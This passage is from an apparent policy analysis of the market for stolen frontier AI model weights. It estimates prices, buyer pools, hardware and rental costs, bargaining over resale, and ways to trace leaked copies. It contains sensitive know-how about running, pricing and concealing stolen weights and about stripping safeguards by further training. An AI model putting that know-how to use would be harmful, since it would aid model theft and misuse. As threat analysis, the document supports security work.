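Neither party to such a sale can sue the other. Williams signed his contracts under a false name and could hardly have asked a court to enforce them. He did have some leverage over Operation Zero, because it wanted updates and more tools, and a broker that advertises for sellers would lose business if they learned that it cheated them. A contractor with one stolen model to sell has much less leverage, because there is nothing left to withhold once the buyer has working weights. The seller would therefore want most of the money before delivery, while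 the buyer would want to pay most of it after.

The buyer has good reason to wait, because stolen weights are hard to inspect. Operation Zero could try an exploit on a device to see whether it worked. A buyer could test a stolen model by asking it questions, but if the developer already sells access to the model, the seller might just be passing the questions on to the developer's own service. A few sample files prove little about the rest. The convincing test is to run the whole model, and a buyer who can do that already has the weights. A cautious buyer will offer less because the files might be fake, incomplete or an open-weight model under another name.

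Payment in stages protects the buyer but costs the seller money. Take the $500,000 contract, and suppose that the seller gives each later payment an 80% chance of arriving, provided that the one before it arrived. The contract is then worth:

$300,000 + 0.8 × $100,000 + 0.8² × $100,000 = $444,000

That is a loss of only 11%, because most of the money came first. Suppose instead that a $2 million contract pays $400,000 at the start and $200,000 a month for eight months, and that each monthly payment has the same 80% chance of arriving if the one before it did. The seller can expect about $1.07 million, just over half the contract price. Williams's payment schedules for most items are not public, so this example shows only that staged payment could account for a large part of a gap like his. Instalments also kept him in contact with the buyer and produced more of the payment records that agents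 later showed him.

The last reason is that there were so few bidders. As far as anyone knows, Williams sold all eight tools to one broker and got the price the broker had already advertised for the most expensive one. He could not use rival bids to raise the price. TeamPCP called its price negotiable and invited offers, as one would expect from a seller that did not know who might want the goods. Fewer organisations can run a frontier model than can use an exploit, so competition among buyers of weights is likely to be weaker still.

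### The sellers nobody hears about

A thief who finds a good buyer and keeps quiet does not appear in court documents or the news. The known cases may therefore include too many failures, which would make resale look less profitable than it is.

This objection is strong where the seller advertised. A seller with a trusted private buyer doesn't need a criminal forum or a public auction, so TeamPCP and the Shadow Brokers may have had poor alternatives. The Shadow Brokers may also not have wanted money at all. A contractor that already deals with government agencies could have better connections and get a much higher price.

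This argument is weaker against the Williams case. He sold tools for more than three years before agents confronted him, and Operation Zero agreed to its prices without knowing how the affair would end. His arrest cut off some income, but no more than $200,000 was still to come from the June 2025 contract, and the total gap between what he was promised and what he is known to have received was about $2.7 million. The $2 million contract was already 20 months old when he was arrested. Unless its payments stretched over several years, most of the shortfall probably had other causes, such as exploits that stopped working. i-Soon's prices come from a company that had been in business for over a decade, so they are not a record of failure either.

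Failed attempts to sell can also stay hidden, because a thief who finds no buyer, or whose buyer takes the files and never pays, has no more reason to talk than one who gets rich. It is therefore hard to say whether including the hidden cases would raise or lower the average.

They could well include a few very large sales, which matter to a contractor that hopes to make one. The best indication of their size is Operation Zero's 2023 advertisement, which offered $200,000 to $20 million for some mobile phone exploits. Williams's best contract was worth $2 million, a tenth of the top offer. Banerjee's guess of $100 million for a stolen frontier model is five times the top offer, which was only an advertised price, from a broker that already had customers for what it bought.

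## Who has the hardware and skill to run the model

Banerjee's $100 million supposes a buyer that can put the model to work, and few organisations can. A party belongs to the buyer pool for stolen weights only if it passes five tests:

1. It wants the weights enough to prefer them to a substitute.
2. It can pay for them.
3. It can run the model.
4. The seller can reach it.
5. The seller can trust it not to cheat or inform.

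The pool of buyers shrinks quickly when each must pass all of these tests. Suppose 100 organisations want the weights, and 40% of those remaining pass each of the other four tests. The number falls to 40, then 16, then about 6, and finally 2 or 3. The 40% figure is invented, and the calculation wrongly assumes the tests are unrelated. An organisation that can spend millions on weights can usually afford computers too. If every organisation that could pay could also run the model, about six buyers would remain.

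Many buyers have no need for stolen weights because an open-weight model or resold access is good enough for them. The rest would first need enough memory to run a stolen model.

### Fitting the weights into memory

To run a large model at a useful speed, its owner normally loads all the weights into the memory of accelerators, the chips that do the calculations. NVIDIA's H100, an older accelerator that is still in wide use, has 80 GB. Dividing the size of the files by 80 GB gives the smallest number of H100s that could hold them. For a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the size of Mistral's Large 4:

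1,050 GB ÷ 80 GB = 13.1, so at least 14 accelerators at one byte per parameter

525 GB ÷ 80 GB = 6.6, so at least 7 accelerators at half a byte

Servers usually hold eight accelerators, so in practice this means two servers or one.

The actual figure is slightly more than half a byte per parameter. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out accelerators, gives the measured size of Kimi K3's files as 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives about 893 GB for 1.6 trillion. Both models store most of their parameters at half a byte, but the files average about 0.56 bytes per parameter because they also contain scaling factors and some parameters at higher precision. At that rate, the 1.05-trillion-parameter model would take up about 585 GB, and eight H100s would hold it with only 55 GB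 to spare.

Much smaller models can still be useful. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single 80 GB accelerator (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026, *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*).

Kimi K3, at the other end of the range, barely fits on one server with eight of NVIDIA's recent B300s and otherwise needs at least 16 B200s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post by the developers of a widely used program for running models. Hyperstack needed 32 H100s, although dividing the model's size by the memory of one H100 suggests that 20 would be enough. Its method of splitting the model requires the number of accelerators to divide evenly into both 96 and 7,168, two of the model's dimensions. The largest such number is 32, and the next one down, 16, would put more on each H100 than it can hold. DeepSeek V4 Pro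 needs less memory and runs on one server with eight H200s, which have 141 GB each.

Only estimates are available for the size of closed models. RAND (2024) cited one that put GPT-4's weights in the terabytes, but it came from a podcast and GPT-4 is now an old model. The uncertainty may not matter much, because a closed model twice the size of Kimi K3 would need at least two B300 servers instead of one, which is a large purchase for a criminal group but a small one for a government.

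### Working memory and long tasks

The accelerators also need room for working memory. As a model works, it stores intermediate results for the tokens it has read or written, so that it does not have to recalculate them for every new word. Roughly:

memory needed = weights + (working memory per token × tokens per task × tasks at once) + overhead

An agent working on a long job, such as a cyberattack across a company network, may accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens of files, commands and notes. Running several such agents at once multiplies the memory needed to hold them.

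Hyperstack's test shows how easy this is to overlook. The company says that its 32 H100s ran Kimi K3 with the full one-million-token limit intact, but its own log shows working memory for only 140,352 tokens across all tasks. Using all the remaining free memory would have raised this to about 540,000, still too few for a single million-token task.

Skill can make up for some missing hardware. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* allows the model its full context of a million tokens on eight B200s but caps it at 86,016 on H200s. vLLM recommends a different set-up for eight H200s, with a cap of 800,000. Most of that ninefold difference probably comes from how the two set-ups divide the model and store its working memory. Even where a million tokens fit, NVIDIA warns that the user will wait minutes for the first word of an answer.

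### Renting the hardware

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for mid-October 2026. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 per accelerator per hour, and the median advertised rate was $3.53. At 730 hours a month, the cost of keeping one copy running would be:

| Model | H100s | At $2.74 an hour | At $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
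| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | $2,000 | $2,600 |
| 1.05 trillion parameters, about half a byte each | 8 | $16,000 | $20,600 |
| 1.05 trillion parameters, one byte each | 16 | $32,000 | $41,200 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | $64,000 | $82,500 |

These estimates leave out staff and storage. But even the highest is under 2% of the $5 million a month that the buyer in the earlier example gained from the model, so rent would not deter a buyer that could afford the weights.

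Finding accelerators to rent may be harder than paying for them. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents in 2026 had risen by 35% for H100s, 120% for B200s and 160% for H200s. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares the search for a cluster to buying drugs. SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find accelerators, so it knows the market well but mostly sees customers that want many of them. A buyer running one private copy needs far fewer. In July, Hyperstack set up 32 H100s and had Kimi K3 answering questions in under an hour. This used spare capacity that cost $64 an hour and that the provider could reclaim at any time.

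Buyers can rent H100s in China despite American restrictions on selling advanced chips there. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports an October 2026 offer to lease 128 servers for five years, at an asking price of about 14.58 yuan (roughly $2) per accelerator per hour. In the same month, a buyer in Beijing was raising its bid for 16 to 32 servers, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*. Sixteen servers would hold four copies of Kimi K3.

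### One private copy or thousands of users

Speed varies even more than memory. Hyperstack's H100s generated 5.8 tokens, or about four words, a second for a single user. A user posting on Moonshot AI's page for its Kimi K3 model reported 16.8 tokens a second on 16 H200s. vLLM's developers reached 118 tokens a second on 16 of NVIDIA's newer GB300s. They reached 370 by adding a small model that predicts several tokens ahead for the large one to check.

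At Hyperstack's speed, writing a million tokens would take two days and cost about $3,000. RAND's 2024 estimate for running a frontier model was under $5 per million tokens. The two figures are for different models and years, but much of the gap comes from the older chips, the slow connections between them, and a cluster that serves only one person. A large developer keeps its accelerators busy by processing many requests at once. The H200 user raised total output from 16.8 to about 147 tokens a second on the same machines by running 54 requests simultaneously.

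A private copy needs few accelerators but uses them inefficiently, which might not matter to an intelligence agency. AISI's simulated attacks used 100 million tokens each. If the model wrote 1% of those and the rest was text it was rereading, the writing alone would take two days on Hyperstack's H100s and under three hours on the GB300s, without the helper model. Either might be acceptable for a hacking operation that lasts weeks.

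A public service has to be both fast and cheap. Serving 1,000 people at once at the H200 user's rate would take 19 such clusters, or 304 accelerators, and each person would receive about two words a second. A better-tuned service could need fewer, since output was still rising when the test stopped. Hyperstack notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators for efficient service. Even if Russia could not run such a service at a competitive price, a much smaller state might run a copy for its own hackers.

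### Software, chips and people

RAND lists only two things a thief needs to use stolen weights: computing power and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. This list is right in principle, but it makes running the model sound easier than it is.

Most of Kimi K3's layers handle long texts in an unusual way, so vLLM's developers had to write new code to run the model efficiently. Moonshot released some of its own code to help, and an independent programmer then made that code faster. A buyer of a stolen closed model can't ask the developer for help and can hardly ask for volunteers in public, so it may have to write the serving software itself.

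Using the model properly also takes knowledge that isn't in the weights. Hyperstack, citing Moonshot's documentation, warns that Kimi K3's answers may become highly unstable if the software running a conversation does not pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it. A buyer that did not know of a similar requirement in a stolen model might get poor answers and conclude that the seller had cheated.

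The type of accelerator also matters. NVIDIA lists only its Blackwell generation, including the B200 and B300, for its own packaged version of Kimi K3. Blackwell chips can calculate directly with half-byte numbers, whereas the H100 and H200 have to expand them first. Hyperstack and the H200 user both showed that the older chips work, but slowly. The connections between servers also affect speed, and vLLM's *Kimi K3* calls for a specialised high-speed network when the model is split across several servers. Hyperstack used ordinary Ethernet, which is one reason it reached only 5.8 tokens a second. A model written for another company's chips would be a bigger problem. Google runs its models on chips it designed itself, so a buyer with NVIDIA hardware would have to adapt the software.

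Running the model takes skilled people, though perhaps not many. The H200 user first tried vLLM, which then had a bug that used 130 GB of memory on each accelerator when about 98 GB should have been enough. The user switched to a rival program, SGLang, solved two more problems and had the model running soon after its release. So one good engineer with published instructions can do it. Without instructions the work would take longer, and a buyer that has to hire such people first may need more than the 1.5 months that the earlier example allowed for sale and setup.

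### Whose computers

The buyer also needs computers whose owner does not object to their use. A government or a large company can use its own machines. Others have to rent, and the provider will want to know who is paying.

Akamai, a cloud company, requires customers to keep a valid credit card on the account and to sign a contract before it supplies some types of accelerator, according to its Korean price page, *클라우드 GPU 요금*. These checks cover payment and identity but not which model the customer plans to run, so they would not necessarily stop anyone from running stolen weights. They would leave a record, though, which may deter a buyer that fears an investigation. One company's terms are weak evidence of how strict other providers are.

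LB.ua, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that criminal and state-linked groups have broken into companies' cloud servers and installed their own AI models to run at the victims' expense. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said one case involved a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States.

The report shows that hackers want computing power badly enough to steal it, but it does not give the size of the models they ran. A model like gpt-oss-120b needs only one accelerator. Kimi K3 took 32 H100s in Hyperstack's test. At October's price, that many would add about $88 an hour to the victim's bill. The victim might well notice, and could then find the weights on its servers. A buyer that had paid millions for an exclusive copy would be foolish to keep it there. Hijacked servers therefore make it easier to run small, free models,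 but probably add very few buyers for stolen frontier weights.

### Comparing the possible buyers

The obstacles differ by type of buyer. The comparison below is a judgement, since no stolen frontier weights are known to have been sold.

| Possible buyer | Ability to run a private copy | Main reason it might not buy |
|---|---|---|
| Rival state with an AI programme | High | It may be the patron already, or may prefer to steal the weights itself |
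| State without an AI programme | Moderate, after hiring or training a few engineers | Open-weight models are free, and the seller may have no contact there |
| AI company | High | Lawsuits, and employees who might talk |
| Other company | Low to moderate | Legal access is cheap and safe |
| Criminal group | Low for frontier models, higher for small ones | Open models and resold access cost far less |
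| Broker | Enough to test the goods, at most | It has to find a final buyer |

States seldom lack the hardware, since even a country with no AI industry could put a few servers in a government building. The contractor would find it harder to reach such a country. It knows officials in the government it works for, but approaching a foreign intelligence agency could expose it to its own government.

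A company is easier to find but harder to trust, because it could report the offer to the developer or the police. Even a willing company would have to share the secret with the engineers who run the model. Two older leaks show how little control a supplier has over people who receive weights. Liu and colleagues recount that Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights were on a public file-sharing network within days. Mistral blamed a leak of one of its models on an employee of a customer with early access. Those recipients had not paid for exclusivity, so they had less reason to guard their copies than a secret buyer would, but any of that buyer's employees could still copy the files or inform on the seller.

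Some criminal groups could pay $64,000 a month for computers. They would also need engineers and a reason to want more than a free model such as GLM 5.3. A gang that specialises in difficult targets might have such a reason, but it would be an exception.

A broker can connect a seller with buyers the seller could not find alone, as Operation Zero did for Williams. But a broker does not increase the number of buyers able to run the model, because they still need the money, hardware and engineers to do so. A broker is also another party that could cheat or inform on the others.

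### Are states in the AI race the only buyers?

Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build human-level AI would buy stolen weights. If so, the contractor most often discussed, a Chinese company that has stolen an American model, would have almost no buyers. China, its patron, already has a copy. The victim is American, so a US agency would be more likely to arrest the seller than to pay it. That leaves a handful of countries with smaller AI programmes, some of which are American allies.

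The hardware evidence suggests that organisations outside the AI race could also run a stolen model. One to four servers can hold the largest open-weight models, and many governments and companies could rent or buy that many. An intelligence agency without an AI programme might want a closed model's cyber abilities for the same reason it buys exploits it could not write itself.

Banerjee is closer to right about who would pay a very high price. A state that uses the model to speed up its own AI research could gain far more than one that uses it for occasional hacking, and it already has the accelerators and staff. Realistic buyers would include a few such states, some intelligence agencies outside the AI race, and perhaps AI companies in the patron's own country. The contractor could approach those companies most easily, but they also deal with the patron, which might hear of the offer or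 give them the weights for free.

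## How cheap copying lets the thief keep a copy and lowers the resale price

The contractor can sell to these buyers only if it still has the weights after delivering them to its patron. Keeping a copy is easy because sending a file leaves the original in place, and storage is cheap. But buyers can copy the files just as easily, and each of them could then compete with the contractor for the next sale.

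### Keeping a copy

A patron that wants the weights to itself can order the contractor to delete its copy, and can even watch it wipe a disk, but the contractor may have another copy somewhere the patron doesn't know to search. Polanski's *Communication networks, externalities and the price of information* lists irreversibility among the properties that set information apart from ordinary goods, meaning that a buyer cannot return it or cancel the trade. Similarly, a thief cannot prove that it has given up a stolen file the way it could by returning a stolen painting.

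The patron therefore can't tell an honest contractor from a dishonest one. If the weights turn up in another country, the patron will suspect the contractor whether or not it deleted its copy. A patron that expects contractors to keep copies may also pay all of them less, since it can't count on being the only holder. So a contractor that deletes the files gains little and gives up the chance of a later sale. It may also have an innocent reason to keep them for a while, as a backup until the patron confirms that the delivered files work.

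A contractor can keep stolen files for years without being caught. Over his career, Harold Martin worked for at least seven private companies, which assigned him to American government agencies, including the NSA. The Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* reports that he took secret documents, on paper and in digital form, from the late 1990s until August 2016 and kept them in his home and car. CyberScoop puts his collection at up to 50 terabytes, the size of 50 copies of a one-terabyte model.

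Martin did this despite working in secure government buildings and being trained to protect classified material. An NSA employee named Pho also kept secret files at home, from 2010 to March 2015, according to the Justice Department (2018). Keeping a copy of stolen weights should be even easier for a hacking contractor that works on its own equipment, because it doesn't have to carry anything out of a building.

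The case is much weaker evidence about selling. DW reports that the judge saw no evidence that Martin had intended to pass the files on, and an AFP story carried by BSS (2019) adds that investigators did not establish whether he had done so. Someone who only stores files gives other people few chances to notice. Even so, the Washington Examiner's *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to nine years in prison for stealing secret documents* (2019) reports that Martin was suspected of being the source for the Shadow Brokers. Prosecutors told the court that agencies often have to treat such material as compromised and may have to change or abandon programmes. A patron that found an unauthorised copy of its stolen weights would have a similar problem, because it could not be sure that no rival had them.

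Stolen weights cost little to store, but they lose value while the thief waits to sell them. If their value halves every four months, they are worth an eighth as much after a year.

### Showing the goods without giving them away

A contractor that decides to sell has to convince a buyer that the copy is worth the price. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) explained why this is hard with any kind of information. The buyer doesn't know what the information is worth until he has it, and once he has it he no longer needs to pay. For example, an inventor can prove that a secret formula works by revealing it, but the customer can then use it without paying.

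Arrow's problem applies only partly to stolen weights, because a buyer can question a model and judge its answers without receiving any files. The contractor can therefore demonstrate what the model does and still have something to sell. If the model has been released, the demonstration proves little, since the contractor might be relaying the developer's public service. An unreleased model has no public service, so if the answers are clearly better than any public model could give, the contractor must have either the weights or a way into the developer's internal systems. Arrow's problem may therefore be mildest for the most valuable models.

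Arrow suggested that a buyer who cannot judge a particular piece of information might go by the average value of similar information in the past. Stolen frontier weights have no such record, and the nearest comparisons include offers of doubtful goods from criminals. Suppose that a buyer would gain $12.5 million from genuine weights, as in the earlier example, but believes that only one offer in five is genuine. If it has to pay before it can check, the most it will pay is:

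0.2 × $12.5 million = $2.5 million

A contractor with genuine weights would get the same low offer as a fraud.

One proposed solution is to release the information gradually and collect payment along the way. Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2022), in *Reselling Information*, attribute this idea to the economists Hörner and Skrzypacz. It suits a collection of facts that are each useful on their own, but not model weights, because the first instalments would be of little use without the rest.

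### One seller and two buyers

Arrow saw a second difficulty, which remains even when the buyer knows exactly what is for sale. Any buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly by copying the information at little or no cost. Ali and colleagues built a theory of prices around this problem. Their simplest example has one seller and two buyers, each of whom would gain 1 from the information. The 1 can stand for any sum, such as the $12.5 million above.

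Each pair of people meets at random times, at rate λ, and everyone discounts later gains at rate r. When a seller and a buyer meet, they agree on the price that gives both the same gain from trading now rather than waiting. Economists call this the symmetric Nash bargaining solution.

Suppose first that buyers cannot resell. If the pair fail to agree, they have to wait for their next meeting, and the delay multiplies whatever each would get by λ/(r + λ). The price p then solves:

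p × (1 − λ/(r + λ)) = (1 − p) × (1 − λ/(r + λ))

The delay costs both sides the same proportion, so p = 1/2. The seller gets half the value from each buyer.

Now suppose that buyers can resell, and that one of them already has the information. The other can buy from the original seller or from the first buyer. A seller who fails to make the sale today may lose it to the competitor, so waiting is worth only γp to that seller, where:

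γ = λ/(r + 2λ)

This is the chance that the buyer meets this particular seller next, reduced to allow for the delay. It is close to 1/2 when meetings are frequent. The buyer can trade with whichever seller comes next, so waiting is worth 2γ(1 − p) to him. Setting the two gains from trading now equal gives:

p(1 − γ) = (1 − p)(1 − 2γ)

p = (1 − 2γ)/(2 − 3γ) = 1/(2 + λ/r)

The last step substitutes for γ. The price is 1/3 when λ/r is 1, 1/12 when it is 10, and 1/102 when it is 100. The price falls this far even though the buyer never meets both sellers at once. Each seller knows that the buyer may meet the other one next, and the buyer loses almost nothing by waiting a short time.

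For stolen weights, the discount rate r should include how fast the model goes out of date as well as ordinary impatience, because a value that shrinks by the same percentage every month affects the price in the same way as a higher discount rate. A value that halves every four months corresponds to an r of about 0.17 a month. If the buyer would gain $12.5 million and meets each seller once every six months on average, λ/r is close to 1 and the price is about $4.2 million. The price falls to $1.6 million with monthly meetings and to less than $500,000 with weekly meetings.

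### Why the first buyer also pays less

A buyer who expects the price to fall can refuse to buy and hope that the other buyer goes first. Ali and colleagues show that if the seller trades with whichever buyer comes along, the first price also falls towards zero as meetings become more frequent. Solving the same bargaining equations for slower markets gives:

first price = (2 + 3λ/r) ÷ (2 + λ/r)²

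The totals below are the seller's earnings, valued on the day of the first sale. The totals with resale account for the chance that the first buyer, rather than the seller, makes the second sale.

| λ/r | First price | Second price | Seller's total with resale | Seller's total if buyers cannot resell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

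At λ/r = 1, the first buyer pays slightly more than half, partly because he may earn something by reselling. At the faster rates, he can expect to earn little from reselling, and the seller loses most of what it could have earned without resale.

A seller can do better by choosing one buyer to go first and refusing to trade with the other until that buyer has paid. The chosen buyer can't wait for the other to buy first, so he pays 1/2. After that sale the price collapses as before, so the seller profits from only one buyer.

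The strategy works only if the seller has a reason to keep refusing the second buyer, which requires a fairly fast market. When λ/r is 10, the seller and the refused buyer together expect about 1.28 from waiting and 1.08 from trading at once, so they wait. When λ/r is 1, they expect about 0.53 from waiting and 1.22 from trading at once, so they would trade.

Ali and colleagues prove that, as meetings become very frequent, no seller can profit from more than one buyer if everyone's decisions depend only on who already has the information. If n buyers each value the information at v and the seller gets a share w of the gains, the seller earns at most wv, compared with nwv if buyers couldn't resell. With six buyers who would each gain $12.5 million and an even split, the seller earns at most $6.25 million with resale, instead of $37.5 million without it.

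Stolen weights resell for less because nobody can make a binding promise not to sell more copies. Buyers worry about resale by other buyers and by the original seller, who has every reason to offer the next customer a lower price. A software company could solve this problem with a copyright, but a thief cannot enforce one.

### Payment before release

In theory, the seller can avoid this result by collecting money before releasing anything. With two buyers, it takes an advance payment of about 1/2 from one, then sells the information to the other, also for about 1/2. Two parties can now sell, so the buyer who paid in advance gets the information for almost nothing more. The seller earns about 1 in total, as much as it would have earned without resale.

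A buyer pays in advance to get the right to go second. Without that right, he might have to go first and pay 1/2 for the information. Only one of the two buyers can go second, so they compete for the right and the seller can charge nearly its full value. With more buyers, the seller collects advance payments from all but one.

In an earlier version of the paper, Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2020) had the seller issue worthless tokens to record who had paid. They also pointed out that the seller must collect from everyone before the first release, and that buyers who arrive later will pay little.

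A contractor would have trouble putting this into practice. The theory assumes everyone knows the information is genuine, but a fraud with no weights could ask for the same advance payments. The Shadow Brokers demanded non-refundable money from bidders and raised little more than $1,000. Buyers would also have to know who else had paid, which would be hard to arrange among customers who want to stay secret. The scheme also depends on the weights becoming cheap and widely available soon afterwards, so an intelligence agency that wanted an advantage over its rivals would be unlikely to pay in advance.

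### A test with real people

The theory assumes that buyers foresee the later fall in price and bargain accordingly. *Two experiments on trading information goods in a network* (Hanaki, Kayaba and colleagues, 2021) tested this with students recruited at Osaka University. Each game had one seller and two buyers, and the information was worth 100 to each buyer. In one version the first buyer could resell the information to the second, while in the other the buyers could trade only with the seller. After each failed negotiation, the game had a 10% chance of ending.

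The theory predicted a first price of about 31 with resale and 42 without it, and a second price of about 15 with resale and 50 without it. In the experiment, first prices were significantly higher when buyers could resell, the opposite of the prediction. Second prices fell, but much less than predicted. Practice did not correct the mismatch, and may have pushed first prices higher still as buyers became keener to buy. Buyers may have counted on income from reselling.

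Hanaki and colleagues then ran a second experiment as an open auction, in which traders competed more directly. The price of the second sale dropped substantially but stayed above the predicted level. The price of the first sale was similar whether or not buyers could resell.

These results suggest that a second seller lowers prices less than the theory implies, but they don't transfer easily to stolen weights. The last buyers were willing to pay the original seller more than the reseller, and this altruism seems to have kept prices from falling further. A government or criminal group buying stolen weights is unlikely to be as altruistic.

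### Who else can sell the weights

The patron also has a copy of the weights, but that copy lowers the contractor's resale price only if the patron is willing to sell it. If it is, the theory implies that the patron, as the first buyer, made the one good payment, and that every later buyer can expect a price close to zero. But a state that ordered the theft to get ahead of its rivals would harm itself by selling to them. If buyers are confident that it won't sell, the contractor is in effect the only seller, and the price moves back towards 1/2.

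This confidence could be misplaced. An official might sell a copy privately, or the patron might give the weights to companies in its own country, which would then have no reason to buy them. The patron's copy probably lowers the price much less than a second seller would, but it removes what may be the richest customer.

Other thieves would lower the resale price even more. A model worth stealing for one government is worth stealing for others, and their contractors may also have kept copies. When λ/r is 10, a second seller lowers the price by five-sixths, from 1/2 to 1/12. A buyer can bargain harder even without proof of a second seller, because the contractor can't prove that it is the only thief, just as it can't prove to its patron that it deleted the files.

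### Rare meetings and secret sales

Underground buyers and sellers meet rarely, which raises the price at each meeting. A buyer who turns down one seller may wait months for another, while the model gets older. But the contractor has to wait too. Counting from the day it starts looking for customers, and assuming that it sells to whichever of the two buyers it meets first, its expected total is:

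| λ/r | Contractor's expected total |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

The contractor does best when buyers and sellers meet infrequently, but not so rarely that the weights lose nearly all their value before anyone buys them. If they meet very often, competition drives the price down to almost nothing. A market for stolen frontier weights would probably be near the slow end, because few buyers could run the model and those buyers are hard to reach. The main danger for the contractor would then be finding no buyer in time, and competition from its own customers would matter less.

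Distrust also slows the market, since many meetings end without a deal, and lowers the price, since a buyer who fears fraud offers less. A buyer who would barely trust the contractor may not trust someone who claims to have bought the weights from it, so the contractor is partly protected from competition by its own customers.

In the theory, everyone knows who has a copy. In an underground market, the second buyer may not know about the first sale, so he can't threaten to buy elsewhere and may pay more. But the first buyer can't be sure that he is the first, and a buyer who suspects that others already have the weights will pay less, even if he is wrong. With customers as cautious as intelligence agencies, secrecy probably lowers the price overall.

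### Buyers who want to be the only ones

Ali and colleagues leave out the harm a buyer may suffer when others get the same information, which matters a great deal for model weights. Polanski includes this harm in his list of the properties of information goods, which he takes from Muto's *An Information Good Market with Symmetric Externalities* (1986). Polanski gives the example of a company that creates a deadly virus and its antidote and offers the know-how to rival countries. Each country that buys it becomes a threat to its adversaries. A stolen model with strong cyber abilities could similarly make each intelligence agency that buys it a threat to its rivals.

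Ali and colleagues note that Muto studied how this kind of harm can deter buyers from reselling. The harm need not be large, because competition has already lowered the resale price. When λ/r is 10, a buyer who resells collects 1/12 of the value. If letting another party have the model harms him by more than that, he is better off not reselling. The contractor then has one fewer competitor and can charge the next customer more.

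But the first buyer knows the contractor can still sell to others, so he will pay less. Ignoring delays, suppose the weights are worth $10 million to a buyer who has them alone and $4 million to each of two buyers who both have them, and that each buyer pays half of what the weights are worth to him. If the first buyer believes a promise of exclusivity, the contractor earns $5 million. If he expects a second sale, he pays only $2 million, and the second buyer pays another $2 million. The contractor then earns $4 million in total, so it would gain by making a promise that buyers believed.

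The contractor has no good way to assure a buyer that it won't resell the weights. Once the first buyer has paid $5 million, a second sale would bring in another $2 million, and the contractor has no continuing trade in weights that breaking its promise would harm. Selling to a broker instead of a final buyer wouldn't help much, since Williams found that a second broker had code he had sold to the first. A powerful state might get a more reliable promise by threatening the contractor. But the contractor already has reason to fear its own patron, which is also a powerful state, and any sale would break its obligations to that patron.

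Exclusivity matters less to buyers that are not rivals. If the weights in the example were worth $7 million to each of two holders, the contractor would earn $3.5 million from each, for a total of $7 million, which is more than the $5 million from an exclusive sale. Two agencies that want the model for unrelated operations might be in this position. But they would also have less reason not to resell the weights, so the contractor would again have to worry about competition from its customers.

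### Selling use of the model

The contractor can avoid most of these problems by keeping the weights on machines it controls and charging customers to use the model. Arrow argued that, without legal protection, the original holder of information can keep an effective monopoly over it only by using it themselves. Customers of a hosted model receive only its answers, so they have no weights to resell. They could train a weaker model on the answers, but that takes time and skill.

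Hosting also makes it easier for the contractor to prove the model's quality. A customer can try the model briefly and pay for more if it is good, so the customer risks only one small payment. The contractor can cut off a customer that stops paying.

In principle, this can pay much better than selling copies. Take two customers that each gain $5 million a month for 2.5 months, and suppose that each pays half of its gain:

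2 × $2.5 million × 2.5 = $12.5 million

Running five separate copies of Kimi K3, at $64,000 a month each, would cost $320,000 a month. A contractor that sold the weights instead would get $6.25 million from the first buyer at the half-value price. When λ/r is 10, a second sale would add only about $1 million, and the first buyer might make that sale before the contractor did.

Such customers are unlikely to exist. Those with the most to gain from a stolen model are probably agencies that need secrecy, and a hosted service would let a foreign government's contractor read their requests. Customers that care less about secrecy can buy discounted access to the developer's own service, so they would pay the contractor only modest fees. At Jet Night's price of $60 a month, the contractor would need more than 1,000 subscribers to cover the rent for a single copy. Arrow also warned that the original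 holder of information may be worse than others at exploiting it. A hacking firm may know how to break into a developer's network but not how to keep a large model running for paying customers.

A hosted service also exposes the contractor for longer than a sale does. The contractor could finish its part in selling a copy within weeks, but it has to keep a service running for as long as it wants the income. The weights stay on running machines throughout, where a hosting company, the police or the patron could find them. The contractor also has to keep taking payments and dealing with customers, any of whom could report it. If it fears its patron, it may well prefer the smaller income from one quick sale.

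## Tracing leaked weights back to the person who sold them

A quick sale still leaves a copy in the buyer's hands, and investigators may one day find that copy or one made from it. They would then have three questions to answer:

1. Does this model derive from the stolen one?
2. Which copy of the stolen model did it come from?
3. Who passed that copy on?

Identifying a leaked model doesn't necessarily reveal where the files came from or who sold them. A developer may prove that a model on a criminal forum is its own without knowing whether the files came from its own servers or a partner company's. Even if it learns that they came from the partner, the seller could be one of the partner's employees, a hacker who broke in, or somebody who bought the files from the hacker. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that a vendor that recognises a leaked copy of its licensed model has proof that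 somebody broke the licence, but doesn't know which customer to sue.

### Recognising the model

A fingerprint is a feature that shows which original model a given model derives from. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes natural features, which a model acquires in ordinary training, from signals that a developer plants. It reserves "fingerprint" for the natural features and calls the planted signals watermarks, but other researchers use the words differently.

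If a thief hasn't altered the files, anyone with both the original and the leaked copy can compare them number by number. Fingerprints matter because a holder may train the model further, perhaps to remove its safeguards, which changes the numbers.

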